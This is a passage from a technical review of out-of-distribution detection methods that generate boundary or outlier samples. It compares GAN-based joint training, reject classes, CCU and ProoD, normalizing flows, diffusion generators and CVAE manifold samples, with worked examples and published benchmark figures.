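| Classifier | Noise: ordinary | Noise: GAN | Worst case: ordinary | Worst case: GAN |
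|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.2 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 54.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 96.9 | 93.2 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| SVHN | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 15.3 |

On SVHN, low confidence spread to noise, and the search found no noise-like input with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, the GAN-trained classifier was much worse than the ordinary one, even on plain noise. The theorem allows both outcomes because it doesn't set the distance from the data at which high confidence begins.

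The comparison with ordinary training is rough because, except on MNIST, the GAN-trained classifier was a VGG network and the ordinary one was a more accurate ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the VGG network had a test error of 11.7% and the ResNet 5.6%. Even without that comparison, the GAN results show that success on one dataset does not carry over to another. They also match the original detection scores, which were nearly perfect for SVHN and poor for CIFAR-10.

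### Would a reject class extrapolate better?

Vernekar and colleagues propose keeping the boundary samples but assigning them to a reject class instead of applying the uniformity penalty. Under the theorem, some class must receive all the probability far from the data. The proof by Hein and colleagues does not determine which class this is, so it could be the reject class, although they had written that a reject option obviously would not help. If it is the reject class in every unbounded region, the classifier will confidently reject inputs far from the data, as a detector should.

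The two-logit example shows why this might work. Let the right-hand logit be 2x and add a reject logit of $s\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$. At the boundary samples, x = 4, the right-hand logit is 8 and the reject logit is 2s, so the reject class wins there if s is greater than 4. The reject logit's slope, s, then also exceeds the right-hand logit's slope of 2, so the reject class wins everywhere further out. Any s above 4 therefore works, whereas the uniformity penalty needed one exact value of c to make the trend at the edge stop at an even split.

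This works only on sides of the data that have boundary samples. If there were none to the left of the left-hand cloud, the classifier could predict "left" for inputs at any distance in that direction. Vernekar and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee, and say success depends on how well the samples follow the edge of the data. In their own GAN tests, the generated samples covered only part of that edge.

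In the two-dimensional experiment, the classifier with a reject class correctly rejected the test points throughout the large square. When Vernekar and colleagues scattered the OOD training points over the whole square, both kinds of classifier did well, and neither was clearly better.

The results on images favour the uniformity penalty, or neither method. Lee and colleagues' comparison, with SVHN images as outliers for CIFAR-10, covered three unseen kinds of input:

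| OOD test images | TNR95, reject class | TNR95, uniformity penalty | AUROC, reject class | AUROC, uniformity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 0.0% | 9.9% | 5.2% | 31.8% |
| LSUN | 0.0% | 10.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 14.1% |

Rounding is again a likely explanation for the AUROCs near zero. The score was one minus the probability of the reject class, and a network that has learned to reject only house numbers would give almost every other image a score that rounds to exactly 1. The detection accuracy of 50% to 52% also suggests that the reject class did not separate the groups. The penalty did better, but its accuracy was still poor, at 50% to 60%.

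Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the reject class failed in this test because the generated samples did not follow the edge of the data well. But the outliers were real SVHN images, so the GAN cannot have caused the failure. A modified version of their explanation still holds. The SVHN images form one cluster far from CIFAR-10, and a classifier can separate the two without learning where CIFAR-10 ends in other directions.

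*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* also tried a reject class, trained with real outliers. It found that the reject class worked less well than the uniformity penalty, but gives no figures. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that the two performed about equally well when the outlier set was large and varied. They also showed that, for ideal classifiers, the scores from both methods depend on the probability that the input is familiar and the probabilities of the known classes.

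These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the training samples were so different:

| Test | OOD training samples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vernekar and colleagues | Points close around the data | Reject class better |
| Vernekar and colleagues | Points spread over the whole square | No clear winner |
| Lee and colleagues | House numbers only | Both poor, reject class worse |
| *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | Large sets of real outliers | Penalty better, no figures |
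| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Large sets of real outliers | About equal |

When the outliers cover most of the space, neither classifier has to extrapolate far, so the choice between them matters little. The argument for a reject class applies when the samples surround the data closely and leave the rest of the space empty, as boundary samples are supposed to. None of the image tests in the table had such samples, so their results are not evidence for or against the argument. Vernekar and colleagues later trained reject classes on samples built from a model of the data manifold.

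### A generator that looks for overconfidence

Another way to reduce the reliance on extrapolation is to find the places where the classifier is wrongly confident and train on those. Lee and colleagues' generator does not do this, since it seeks inputs on which the classifier is already unsure. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed its goal. Their method is called ConfGAN, and its generator is trained to *raise*

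$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[KL(P_\theta(\cdot \mid G(z)) \,\|\, U)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\bigr]$$

Lee and colleagues train their generator to lower this sum, but with the arguments of the KL divergence in the opposite order. The first term is now large when the classifier is confident, and the second is large when the discriminator assigns the sample a low probability of being real. With β = 1 and ten classes, a sample contributes 1.79 if the discriminator gives it a 1% chance of being real and the classifier labels it with 91% confidence. An equally confident prediction on a typical training image contributes 1.11, and a uniform prediction on a distant sample contributes −0.01.

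With the sign changed, the discriminator and the generator no longer compete, because both do better when the artificial samples are easy to recognise. The generator competes with the classifier instead. The classifier learns to give uniform predictions on each batch of samples, while the generator moves to inputs where the classifier's confidence is still high. The classifier learns most from these inputs because the penalty's derivative is largest there.

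ConfGAN uses a different KL direction for each network. The classifier still lowers KL(U‖P), which Sricharan and Srivastava prefer because it pushes predictions towards uniform more strongly. The generator raises KL(P‖U), which is a better measure of confidence. In the earlier ten-class example, KL(U‖P) was higher for a tie between two classes than for a confidence of 0.91 in one class, so raising it would push the generator towards the tie. KL(P‖U) reverses this order, at 1.48 for the tie and 1.80 for the confident prediction.

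Sricharan and Srivastava tested ConfGAN on two tasks. In the first, a small network learned the 47 classes of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and images of clothing from FashionMNIST served as OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues' generator produced what looked like complete characters, while ConfGAN produced well-defined fragments. ConfGAN detected the clothing much better than Lee and colleagues' method, and nearly as well as a classifier trained on FashionMNIST images as outliers. In the second task, a VGGNet learned CIFAR-10, with SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN as OOD data. ConfGAN beat Lee and colleagues' method on all three, improving AUROC by about 12% on average.

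The evidence is thin because this short workshop paper presents its results only in figures, does not report variation between runs, and does not specify whether the 12% is relative or in percentage points. On CIFAR-10, β was 0.1. If Lee and colleagues' method was run with the same value, the training loss may have done little to stop its generator from imitating the training images, which would make the method easy to beat.

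The character fragments suggest that the generated samples may not reach far from the data. Nothing in the loss keeps them close, and Sricharan and Srivastava see their ability to span a much larger space as an advantage, but fragments are still fairly close to characters. The paper has no test on noise or on inputs spread over the whole box, so it does not establish that the generator finds the distant regions where a ReLU network is overconfident. The theorem still applies to the trained classifier whether or not the generator finds them.

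### Building low confidence into the classifier

Meinke and Hein changed the architecture instead, so that low confidence far from the data no longer depends on training samples. Their method is called Certified Certain Uncertainty, or CCU. It combines an ordinary softmax classifier with two density models, one for familiar inputs and one for OOD inputs:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,\hat p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,\hat p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

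CCU's formula has the same form as the ideal classifier under the confidence loss, with λ in place of β. A network trained with the confidence loss can approximate the formula only where it has training samples, whereas CCU uses the formula to compute its output everywhere, including where there are no samples.

The guarantee holds because the OOD density fades more slowly than the familiar one. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and the OOD Gaussians are at least twice as wide as the familiar ones, so the OOD density must dominate far enough away. Suppose there is one Gaussian of each kind in one dimension, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 (familiar) and 2 (OOD), and λ = 1. Even if the softmax classifier is completely certain of one of ten classes, the confidence of the combined output is 0.70 at the centre, 0.38 at a distance of 2, 0.16 at 3 and 0.104 at 4. With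 more dimensions, the ratio of familiar to OOD density at the centre is far larger, so confidence on familiar inputs can stay close to 1.

For any small ε, Meinke and Hein's theorem gives a distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K, where K is the number of classes. A second result bounds the confidence over a region around a given input. Meinke and Hein used this bound to choose the regions for their worst-case test of the GAN method, so the test's design favors CCU. CCU's AUROC was 100% on all five datasets.

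The drawback of the guarantee is that 5.3% of the familiar CIFAR-10 test images also had a confidence below 11%, almost an even split across the ten classes. Test error also rose, only from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 but from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

CCU also needs OOD training data, and Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images. On real OOD images, it did about as well as Outlier Exposure trained on the same collection. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 94.2% for CCU and 95.3% for Outlier Exposure. CCU's density models therefore control confidence far from the data, but it relies on training with real outliers to lower confidence on OOD inputs near the data.

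Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein acknowledge in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021) that CCU gives no guarantee for inputs close to the data, because Gaussian mixtures are too simple to describe complex images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) addressed these inputs by training a network so that an upper bound on its confidence stays low around each out-of-distribution example. The paper reports almost no loss of accuracy, but Meinke and colleagues object that the bounds are useful only for rather shallow networks, which limited accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 91%.

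Their own method, ProoD, replaces the density models with a separate network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. The final prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's output and a uniform distribution over the classes, with that probability as the weight on the classifier's output. With ten classes, if the probability is at most 0.2 throughout a small region around an OOD image, the confidence there cannot exceed 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs.

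To control confidence on distant inputs as well, Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the last layer of the separate network to be negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so as they grow with distance, they can only lower the estimated probability that the input is familiar. The classifier itself can have any architecture, and Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary OOD detection.

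ProoD also trains on OOD examples, so it still needs a good source of them. In such a classifier, however, boundary samples would only have to cover the region around the data, because the architecture would keep confidence low farther away.

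## Why is the joint training unstable, and what has been tried?

Joint training is unstable because it changes three networks at once, and the best update for each depends on the current state of the others. Researchers have tried adding a loss term to keep the samples varied, generating a classifier's internal features instead of pixels, and replacing the GAN with a different kind of generator. Most recent methods avoid the problem by using a pretrained generator.

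### Conflicts between the updates

The generator and the discriminator oppose each other, since one lowers the GAN term and the other raises it. The generator also loses its training signal if the discriminator becomes too accurate. In the loss that Lee and colleagues use, a generated sample contributes log(1 − D), whose derivative with respect to the discriminator's logit is −D. The gradient moving a sample towards the data therefore has a magnitude of 0.5 when the discriminator outputs 0.5, but only 0.01 when it outputs 0.01, so the samples furthest from the data get the weakest correction. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to raise log D instead, which gives a magnitude of 0.99 in the second case, but this also changes the balance between the GAN term and the KL term.

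The GAN and KL terms also pull generated samples in opposite directions. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.91, the KL term's pull is 0.81β, so it can be stronger than the GAN term's pull when the discriminator is accurate and weaker when the discriminator is inaccurate. A single value of β may therefore not suit a whole training run.

The classifier further complicates training because it defines the KL term and changes in every round. At the start, its predictions are close to uniform everywhere, so the KL term is near zero and the generator learns to imitate the data. As the classifier learns the labelled images, the KL term grows for samples that resemble them, and the generator has to move away from the distribution it has just learned.

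### Does alternating training have to converge?

Lee and colleagues argue that their algorithm must converge because it lowers the objective in every round. This would be nearly right if the discriminator stayed fixed. The generator and the classifier both minimize the joint objective, so its value would keep falling if their steps were small enough and computed on the whole training set. If the objective also had a lower bound, its value would converge, although the networks could keep changing.

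The discriminator's step raises the objective, so the objective can be higher at the end of a round than at the start. The algorithm also estimates each step from a small batch of images, so even a step meant to lower the objective can raise it.

A game with two numbers shows why convergence does not follow. Let f(x, y) = xy, where one player changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone. With step size η, alternating gradient steps give

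$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_{t+1}$$

Starting from (1, 1) with η = 1, the players move as follows:

| Round | x | y | f after x moves | f after y moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After six rounds they are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps only lengthen the cycle, which takes about 63 rounds with η = 0.1. Substituting the two updates shows that $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ has the same value after every round. For η below 2, this quantity is zero only at the equilibrium, so players who start anywhere else never reach it.

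The example refutes the argument for convergence, but it does not prove that joint training always cycles. Adding a small term such as $0.1x^2$ to f makes the players spiral inwards when the steps are small. The joint confidence loss might contain enough damping to do the same, but Lee and colleagues do not show that it does. They stopped training after a fixed 100 passes through the data, so if the networks were still cycling, the result depended partly on when they stopped.

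### Mode collapse and the pull-away term

The generator's loss is an average over its samples, so if the discriminator and classifier stayed fixed, the generator could minimise it by producing only the sample with the lowest loss. That sample's loss rises only when the discriminator is next updated and learns to recognise it. The generator may then collapse onto a different sample.

In an ordinary GAN, this makes the samples less varied. In joint training, it also means the classifier learns low confidence only on the part of the edge where the samples currently lie. Once the samples move elsewhere, the penalty no longer applies there, and training on nearby labelled images can make the classifier confident again. This could explain the incomplete coverage that Vernekar and colleagues found, although they did not report how the samples moved during training.

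Lee and colleagues' optional pull-away term counters collapse by penalising cosine similarity between the samples in a batch. Each cell below gives TNR95 and then AUROC, in percent:

| Classifier | OOD test images | Joint training | With pull-away term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 97.6 | 92.3 / 98.1 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.0 / 99.6 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 98.9 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
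| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 25.4 / 66.8 | 13.2 / 69.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 35.0 / 72.0 | 44.8 / 78.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 39.1 / 75.1 | 49.1 / 80.7 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the term raised TNR95 by about 10 points on two datasets but lowered it by 12 points on the third, SVHN, to slightly below the 13.7% from ordinary training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.4% to 80.6%. Without figures for the variation between runs, we can't tell whether the drop on SVHN is a real effect or an unlucky run.

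The term also measures coverage poorly, because cosine similarity compares only directions from the origin. In the earlier example with two clouds, the points (−8, 0) and (8, 0) are on opposite outer sides of the data, yet their squared cosine similarity is 1, the same as for two identical points. Lowering the term would push these samples away from a useful arrangement.

### Larger images

Lee and colleagues generated only 32-by-32-pixel images. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* did not re-test their method on Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel images), Places365 (1.8 million photographs of scenes) or text, saying that DCGANs "cannot stably generate such images and text reliably". The paper reports no failed attempts to generate them.

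Later GANs overcame much of the limit for images. BigGAN (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) generated realistic ImageNet pictures at up to 512 by 512 pixels. It needed class labels and very large batches, and its training still collapsed eventually, so Brock and colleagues used versions saved before the collapse. Generating boundary samples is also a different task from producing realistic pictures, because the generator has to stay at the edge of the data while the classifier changes.

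The scores Sun and Liu list for the GAN method suggest that this second task remained hard. The average FPR95 was 85.4% with 100 ImageNet classes as training data and 87.4% with CIFAR-100. Random guessing would give 95%. According to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), the diffusion-based Dream-OOD was the first method to generate photo-realistic, high-resolution outliers for OOD detection.

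### OpenGAN: generating features and choosing a checkpoint

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) first trains an ordinary classifier and freezes it. It then trains a GAN on feature vectors, which are the 512 numbers that the classifier computes for each image just before its last layer. The generator therefore has to produce only 512 values, compared with 12,288 for a 64-by-64 colour image, and the classifier no longer changes while the GAN trains.

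The discriminator itself serves as the detector. The full version learns from familiar features, real outliers and generated features:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log(1 - D(x))] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

A second version, OpenGAN-0, sets $\lambda_o$ to zero, which makes it an ordinary GAN. Kong and Ramanan still need some real outliers to choose among discriminators saved at different points in training. The choice matters because a perfectly trained GAN ends with a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere and so detects nothing. In their tests, the best discriminators came from the middle of training, and longer training did not reliably help. How well a discriminator recognised generated samples did not predict how well it recognised real OOD images, so generated samples could not replace real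 outliers for choosing a discriminator.

In one experiment, the classifier learned the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST or Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The published averages include cases where the outliers for training or selection came from the same dataset as the test images. Leaving those out gives these average AUROCs:

| Detector | Pixels | Features |
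|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier trained on real outliers | 51.2% | 89.3% |
| OpenGAN-0, real outliers for selection only | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| OpenGAN, trained on real outliers too | 95.9% | 98.0% |

On average, generated samples clearly helped here, and features worked better than pixels. But when Kong and Ramanan used CIFAR-10 images to choose the pixel version of OpenGAN-0, its AUROC on MNIST digits was only 55.0%. They warn that a biased selection set could seriously harm the detector. The OOD images were also easy to tell from TinyImageNet, and resizing may have made detection even easier.

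In a harder test, the detector had to find unknown objects in Cityscapes, such as strollers, pixel by pixel. OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 70.9% on features, slightly below the 72.1% of a plain confidence threshold. On pixels, it trained successfully only when it generated 64-by-64 patches instead of whole images, and its AUROC was 54.9%. Training on real outliers raised the feature version's AUROC to 88.5%, but a binary classifier trained on the same outliers without a generator reached 86.1%.

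OpenGAN also did poorly in the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, scoring close to chance on CIFAR-10. Kong and Ramanan had reported 97.3% on a different CIFAR-10 test, with six classes as familiar and four as unknown. By their description, that score comes from the same validation set they used to choose the discriminator, which would inflate it. OpenGAN therefore manages instability by choosing a discriminator from a good point in training, which works only if the available outliers are similar enough to later ones.

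### Replacing the GAN with a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow is a generator made of invertible steps. In one direction, the network f turns an image x into a noise vector of the same size, and in the other it turns Gaussian noise into an image. Unlike a GAN, it gives an exact density for every image:

$$p(x) = p_z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $p_z$ is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training raises the average log density of the real images and needs no discriminator. It also discourages mode collapse, because lowering the density of a tenth of the training images by a factor of a million would raise the flow's average loss by about 1.4.

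Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, replaced Lee and colleagues' GAN with a flow. The classifier still uses the confidence loss, and the flow learns to lower

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{in}}}[\log p(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\bigl[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr]$$

where λ has the role of β. No network now tries to raise the total, so Lee and colleagues' argument for convergence fits this version much better than their own. With small steps on the full training set, the combined loss would fall in every round.

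The drawback is that the flow must keep covering the ordinary data. For a fixed classifier and a flow of unlimited capacity, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\mu + \lambda\, KL(x)}$$

where KL(x) is the KL term at x and μ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 1, and the classifier has a confidence of 0.91 on 99% of familiar inputs and gives an even split on the remaining 1%. Then 47% of the flow's samples would be inputs on which the classifier is unsure, and 53% would be ordinary familiar ones. The corresponding formula for an ideal GAN gives 82% and 18%. In theory, then, a flow is easier to train but worse at avoiding the data.

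The published comparison on CIFAR-10 favours the flow, but the GAN figures in it are lower than the ones Lee and colleagues reported for joint training. The accuracy that Grcić and colleagues list for the GAN, 80.27%, is the one that Lee and colleagues give for training on samples from an ordinary GAN, so the comparison may have used the wrong variant. The table gives TNR95 and then detection accuracy, in percent:

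| OOD test images | GAN, as listed in the flow paper | Joint training, original figures | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 12.7 / 65.9 | 25.4 / 74.2 | 14.8 / 78.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 28.1 / 73.2 | 35.0 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 73.3 |
| LSUN | 26.8 / 73.2 | 39.1 / 77.8 | 46.5 / 79.3 |

Compared with the original figures, the flow had a higher TNR95 only on LSUN, and higher detection accuracy on LSUN and SVHN. Lee and colleagues had tuned β for each OOD dataset, while Grcić and colleagues did not tune λ this way, which makes the flow's results more impressive. But Grcić and colleagues' classifier was also more accurate, at 86.0% compared with 81.4%, so the generator may not explain the whole difference.

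These flows are mainly used for labelling every pixel of a street scene. A flow can generate patches of different sizes, which the researchers paste into training photographs as artificial unknown objects. The segmentation network then learns to give uniform predictions inside the patches. On a test for small objects on the road, average precision was 3.9% with ordinary training, 4.9% with patches of noise and 6.8% with patches from the flow. Dividing the logits by 10 raised the last figure to 16.5%, but the paper does not report its effect on the other two.

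### Keeping bad samples from harming the classifier

*Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, deals with flow samples that look too much like real scenes. The classifier is rightly confident on these samples, but the KL term penalises that confidence and can override what the classifier learns from the labelled pixels. The classifier may then flag ordinary objects as unknown.

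Their method, NFlowJS, replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which cannot exceed log 2. They argue that the unbounded KL penalty causes very large gradients. Its derivative with respect to a logit never exceeds λ, however, so the size of the penalty is not the whole explanation. The larger difference is in how hard each penalty pushes down the top logit when the classifier is nearly certain. With ten classes and λ = 1, the values are:

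| Confidence | KL penalty | Push from KL | JSD penalty | Push from JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.91 | 1.85 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.99999 | 10.0 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.00006 |

The JSD gives almost no weight to samples on which the classifier is certain. This protects the classifier when the generator copies real scenes, but it also means that training barely corrects the classifier when it is certain about an unfamiliar sample.

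NFlowJS also trains the segmentation network and the flow separately before training them together, so that the classifier does not overfit to the artificial patches. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2023) likewise starts with a trained flow, then changes it slowly, with a learning rate of one millionth.

Grcić and colleagues tested several versions of their method on StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes containing unusual objects. Average precision was 12.1% for NFlowJS and 16.7% for their best version with generated patches, compared with 23.8% for a similar method trained on real outliers. The flow made it possible to train without real outliers, but the results were worse than with them. The researchers see more use for it in fields such as satellite imagery, where they found standard photo collections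 unsuitable as outliers.

The flow's density cannot serve as the detector. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. They explain that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, not what an image shows. This is also a concern for generated samples, since an image at the edge of the flow's density may have unusual textures without showing an unfamiliar kind of object.

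Other researchers have trained the generator and classifier separately or moved the flow into feature space. *NFAD* (2019) trains a flow first, samples from the low-density tails of its distribution, and then trains a classifier to recognise the samples as anomalies. Training the classifier therefore cannot disrupt the flow, but it also cannot influence which samples the flow generates. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) trains the flow on an object detector's features as part of the detector's overall loss, and selects generated features with a density threshold. It is unclear whether feature space or image space is better in general. Kong and Ramanan got better results with features, whereas Grcić and colleagues found that outliers generated in feature space did worse than generated image patches.

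### Generators from 2025 and 2026

GANs are hard to tune even when the inputs are much smaller than photographs. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) uses a GAN's discriminator to recognise unfamiliar movements by the wearer of a robotic ankle support. The GAN was the hardest to tune of the approaches in the paper. The researchers chose most of its settings by watching the relative strength of the generator and the discriminator, which meant managing by hand the same conflict that affects joint training. They used both familiar and OOD validation data to develop the models.

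The newer image generators avoid that conflict by starting with a trained diffusion model. *GOOD* (2025) leaves both the diffusion model and the classifier unchanged. As the diffusion model produces an image, signals from the classifier, one based on pixels and one on features, steer it towards low-density regions. The classifier still guides the samples, as in Lee and colleagues' method, but during generation instead of during training. Sun and Liu also separate the steps, first training an encoder, then choosing points at the edge of its feature space and turning them into images with Stable Diffusion.

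Detection scores are much better than for the GAN method. With 100 ImageNet classes as training data, Sun and Liu list an average FPR95 of 17.7% for *GOOD* and 14.8% for the best version of their own method, compared with 85.4% for the GAN. Part of this gap probably comes from the diffusion models' extra training data, not from stability. *GOOD* acknowledges that the diffusion model's training data may limit the variety of its outliers. This could be a serious restriction for specialised images, such as medical scans, that are rare or absent in that data.

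## Can boundary samples be built from a model of the data manifold?

A GAN finds the edge of the data by trial and error while the classifier keeps changing. Another approach is to learn the shape of the data first, then calculate where its edge lies. Vernekar and colleagues did this in the same paper as their sphere experiment. On small greyscale images, their classifier accepted far fewer OOD inputs than one trained with Lee and colleagues' GAN, except when telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Other researchers have since tried related methods on colour photographs, where the gains depended heavily on the kind of OOD image.

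### The manifold hypothesis

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, but hardly any choice of those numbers looks like a handwritten digit. The images that do look like digits vary in a few ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the size of a loop. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, because two numbers are enough to specify any point on it.

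Vernekar and colleagues also assume that each class has its own manifold, with few data in between. An OOD image can then lie off the manifolds, like a digit with speckles in the background, or on one but outside the region where training data occur, like a digit with an extreme slant. Vernekar and colleagues generate both kinds, which they call type I and type II respectively.

### Learning the manifold

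They model the manifolds with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). An ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over short vectors z, called latent codes, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] - KL\bigl(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\bigr)$$

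The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the original image well. The second keeps the codes close to a simple distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. In the conditional version, the encoder and decoder also receive the class label, so one decoder can represent a separate manifold for each class.

The codes had 8 numbers for MNIST and 10 for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Because a code is much shorter than an image, the decoder can only produce images on a low-dimensional surface, which serves as the model of the manifold. Generating the samples does not involve the classifier, which avoids the conflicting updates that make joint training unstable.

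### Both types of sample on a circle

Suppose the decoder turns a single number z into a point on a circle of radius 1:

$$g(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$$

The data are points in the plane, and the manifold is the circle. One class occupies an arc around 60°, and its codes have a standard deviation of 10°.

For a type I sample, we start from a training point x and find the directions that lead off the manifold. The Jacobian J of the decoder contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the code, so its columns point along the manifold. A direction v is perpendicular to the manifold if

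$$J^T v = 0$$

All such directions together form the left null space of J. The type I sample is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$$

where v is a random direction of length 1 from the left null space, and β here is the distance moved, not the weight of a penalty. At 60°, x is (0.50, 0.87) and J is (−0.87, 0.50), so v is either (0.50, 0.87) or its opposite. With β = 0.2, the sample is (0.60, 1.04), just outside the circle, or (0.40, 0.69), just inside it.

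For a type II sample, Vernekar and colleagues fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the codes of each class. They draw codes from the surface

$$(z - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu) = r^2$$

and decode them. This surface is an ellipsoid, and they choose r so that it encloses 95% of the training codes. With a single latent number, the ellipsoid reduces to two points, here 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, at 40.4° and 79.6°. They decode to (0.76, 0.65) and (0.18, 0.98), which are both on the circle.

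Type I samples therefore line the arc on both sides, and type II samples close off its ends. Neither type depends on where a classifier has low confidence, so the method has no built-in bias toward the gaps between classes. In the sphere experiment, these samples visibly surrounded the data, unlike the GAN's samples.

The last step is to train a classifier with a reject class on the labelled images and both types of sample. Vernekar and colleagues chose a reject class because they expected it to extrapolate better than a uniformity penalty.

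### Results on greyscale images

The table shows the FPR95, the percentage of OOD images accepted. "Ordinary" is a plain confidence threshold on an ordinarily trained classifier. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

| Familiar images | OOD images | Ordinary | GAN-trained | ODIN | Manifold samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 1.6 |
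| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.6 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 39.0 | 59.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Uniform noise | 96.9 | 71.0 | 99.4 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 23.0 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | EMNIST letters | 25.3 | 22.1 | 26.4 | 3.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, first 5 classes | Other 5 classes | 73.5 | 55.8 | 29.2 | 19.7 |

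The manifold samples gave by far the best result in most rows. Their lead over the GAN method is partly due to the GAN's poor performance here. In five of the eight rows, including MNIST against letters and Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the GAN-trained classifier did worse than the ordinary one.

The exception is telling digits 0–4 from 5–9, where the ordinary classifier did slightly better than both methods that generate samples. This failure is important because boundary samples should help most with unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones. On the equivalent split of Fashion-MNIST, however, the manifold samples did much better than the GAN.

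Another test used points on a sphere in all 784 dimensions, as far from the origin as the most distant training image. The Fashion-MNIST classifier trained on manifold samples accepted 0.6% of these points, while the GAN-trained classifier accepted 99.3% and the ordinary one 97.2%. This fits the expectation that a classifier whose reject class is trained on samples close to the data will also reject inputs further out, at least at this distance.

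Accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

The manifold method was much more consistent than its strongest competitor, a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class. That detector accepted only 2.4% of MNIST digits when the familiar images were Fashion-MNIST, but 94.2% of Fashion-MNIST images when the roles were reversed.

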